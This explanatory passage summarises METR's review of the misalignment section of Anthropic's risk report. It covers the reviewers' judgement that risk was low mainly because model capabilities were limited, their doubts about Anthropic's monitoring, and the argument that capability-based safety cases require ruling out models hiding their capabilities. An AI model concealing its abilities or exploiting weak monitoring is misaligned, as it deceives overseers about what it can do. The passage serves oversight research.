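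Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

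Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

People can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to carry out an attack, without knowing its beliefs or goals. But they have to be sure that the model isn't hiding what it can do, so Anthropic's report argues separately that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger. Even without a sudden change, a more capable model will need a new argument, since earlier models may have been harmless only because they were too weak to do much damage.
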